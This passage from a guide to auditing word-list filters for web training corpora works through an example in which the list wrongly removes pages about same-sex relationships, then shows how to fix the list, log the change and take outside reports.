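where *z* is 1.96. Stranisci and colleagues used this method in their audit of filters and guardrails, and left regions with fewer than 50 sentences out of their main comparison.

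People from the affected groups then read all 800 pages without knowing which ones the list removed. Deas and colleagues similarly had three African American English speakers judge texts from C4 with and without the list. Stranisci and colleagues asked about both the harm of keeping a text and the harm of removing it. Those questions are worth copying, although the study relied on two student interns. At least three people should read each page, and the developer should report how often they disagree.

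| | Same-sex relationships | Other relationships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages sampled | 400 | 400 |
| Pages the list removed | 120 | 32 |
| Share removed | 30% (26–35%) | 8% (6–11%) |
| Pages the reviewers would keep | 330 | 375 |
| Of those, pages the list removed | 66 | 12 |
| Share of harmless pages removed | 20% (16–25%) | 3.2% (1.8–5.5%) |

The last row shows that the list removed a fifth of the harmless pages about same-sex relationships, about six times the rate for the other pages. The two intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

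To correct the list, the developer looks at which entries caused the mistakes. Of the 66 harmless pages about same-sex relationships that the list removed, 48 contained no listed word except "sex", usually in "same-sex". Deleting that entry would restore those 48 pages and cut the share of harmless pages removed from 20% to 5.5%. It would also restore 6 of the 54 unwanted pages the list had removed. For these pages, deleting the entry is worthwhile unless keeping one unwanted page is more than eight times as bad as losing one harmless page.

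The entry "sex" affects many other subjects too, so the developer should also check a general sample of the pages that only this entry removes. A narrower fix would be to ignore the word when it follows "same-". Either way, the developer should test the new list on fresh pages, because a correction tends to look better on the sample used to devise it.

Other teams have corrected lists after looking at what the lists removed. The RefinedWeb team took wrongly listed sites off its copy of the Toulouse list, and Google researchers deleted the terms that had removed the most text from mC4. Neither team started by comparing how the list treated different groups of people.

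The developer should then log the change, with the date, the reason, the approver's name, and the removal rates before and after. In this example, the log would record that deleting "sex" cut wrongful removals from 20% to 5.5% in the original sample, along with the result for the fresh sample. GitHub keeps a dated history of edits to the Shutterstock list, and the Toulouse list has an archive of past versions. These records show which entries changed, but not how much text each change removed or restored. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing every list with figures for how often it flags text about different groups, and a log like this would provide them.

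An audit can miss mistakes on subjects that nobody thought to sample, so other people need a way to report them. Dodge and colleagues set up a public forum for problems with C4 and a searchable index of the corpus, though they planned to host the index only until the end of 2021. A developer could also let authors enter a web address to check whether the list had removed the page, and because of which word.
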